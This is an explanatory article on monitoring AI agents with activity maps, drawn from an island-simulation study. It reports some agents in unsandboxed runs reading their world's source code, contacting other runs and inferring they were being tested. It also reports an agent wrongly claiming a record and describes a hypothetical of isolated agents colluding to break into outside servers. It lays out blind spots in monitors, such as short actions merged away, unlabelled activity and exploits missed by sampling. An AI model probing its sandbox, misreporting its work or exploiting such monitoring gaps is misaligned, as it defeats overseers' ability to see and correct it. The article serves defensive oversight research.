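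The researchers watched replays and made a list of activities. Claude Opus 4.7 then divided each hour's transcript into consecutive periods and labeled each one. The 25 activity labels fell into five categories: building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments. Further labels covered work on the agent's own files, resting, and times when the model was unavailable.

The runs began identically but soon diverged. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, some within a few hours and one only in the last hour. Four built a tower at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures such as a butterfly and a sailboat, and a heat map of its positions shows that it never stood on a raised platform. It may not have known how to reach one. The other twelve agents had all written in their notes that they could reach platforms by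 combining a jump with a move, but agent 12 had not.

Cloos and colleagues counted how many different activities in the catalogue each agent tried, and they acknowledge that a fixed list limits the diversity this count can show. No agent could score above 25, and agent 12's butterfly and sailboat count as the same activity, drawing.

The labelling rules would cause more trouble in safety work. Every period had to last at least five minutes, and the labeller merged anything shorter into a neighbouring activity. This keeps a history of play readable, but it could hide a short unsafe action, such as deleting a database, which an agent can do in seconds. The agent also received a warning five minutes before each reset, and the labeller ignored everything the agent did after that, about a twelfth of the run.

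Anyone monitoring with an ethogram should have two labellers label the same records independently. Their overall agreement can be misleading when suspicious behaviour is rare. If each labeller marks 2% of periods as suspicious and they agree on 97% of all periods, only a quarter of the periods marked by one are also marked by the other. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.23, which is poor. Two copies of one model may agree more often simply because they make the same mistakes.

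### Places nobody listed

The most worrying behaviour in the island study took place outside the simulated world. In early runs without a sandbox (a barrier between the agent and the rest of the computer), some agents read the source code that defined their world. Some came across other runs and began to interact with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. On a position map, these agents could have looked the same as resting ones, because their bodies could have been standing still throughout. The ethogram also has no label for reading the source code, and the nearest is probably work on the agent's own files. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding a sandbox.

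The same gap could hide something much more serious. Suppose several agents in a cybersecurity test are meant to be isolated from each other but find a way to exchange messages and then break into an outside company's servers. A map of the files and tools the test was supposed to involve would have no cell for the messages or the servers.

More data would not fill such a gap, because the software either drops events that don't fit the list or assigns them to the wrong cell. Building the list from the log is safer. An observer can record every outgoing connection at the edge of the system and add each destination to the map when it first appears. Anything the software can't classify should go into an "other" cell that someone regularly reads. This still misses traffic that bypasses the recording point, so the observer should also check records kept outside the agent's system, such as those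 of the services the agent could contact.

Some unexpected behaviour is harmless. Six of the island agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The designers didn't know their simulator allowed this, because another AI model had added the rule while writing the code. An alarm for unexpected behaviour would flag this discovery just as it would flag an agent reading the source code.

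### Maps and transcripts

Unlike an animal, a language-model agent leaves a written record of its reasoning, so an observer could read the transcript instead of using a map. Cloos and colleagues consider this an advantage that biologists lack, and it often is. The transcript can show that an agent opened a password file to fix a login error, while a map shows only that it opened the file. A reader also doesn't need a list of places, and so can notice behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

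Agents are often wrong about what they have done. On the island, agent 10 celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked the timings, realised that it had been grabbing the cube again before it could fly, and cancelled the record. Someone who read only the celebration would have believed it, but a log of the cube's position would have shown the error immediately. Another agent decided that the ring travelled farther than other objects for aerodynamic reasons, but the simulator did not model aerodynamics. GPT-4o's description of itself as cautious in the mouse arena was similarly unreliable.

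An observer can sometimes run an experiment to test an explanation drawn from a transcript. Almost all the island agents had learned to make extra blocks by throwing the rock hard enough. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from agent 2's notes, the average number of five-block towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, and its scores on three other tasks did not change. Agent 7's notes included a false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and deleting it led to taller towers. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the notes alone that the agents acted on what they had written.

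Maps are most useful when there are too many transcripts to read. Suppose an agent exploits a loophole in 50 of 10,000 runs, and a reviewer has time to read 40. A random sample of 40 has only an 18% chance of including the exploit. But if the runs are ranked by how unusual they look on a map, and 25 of the 50 are in the top 100, reading 40 of those 100 would turn up about ten cases. If the exploit doesn't show on the map, the ranking is no better than chance, and it can be worse if exploiting runs look especially ordinary. The reviewer could instead read 20 runs from the top of the ranking and 20 at random. The first 20 would still include about five cases of an exploit that shows on the map. If the exploit doesn't show, the random 20 have only about a 10% chance of including it in a single review, but the chance of having found it grows with every review.
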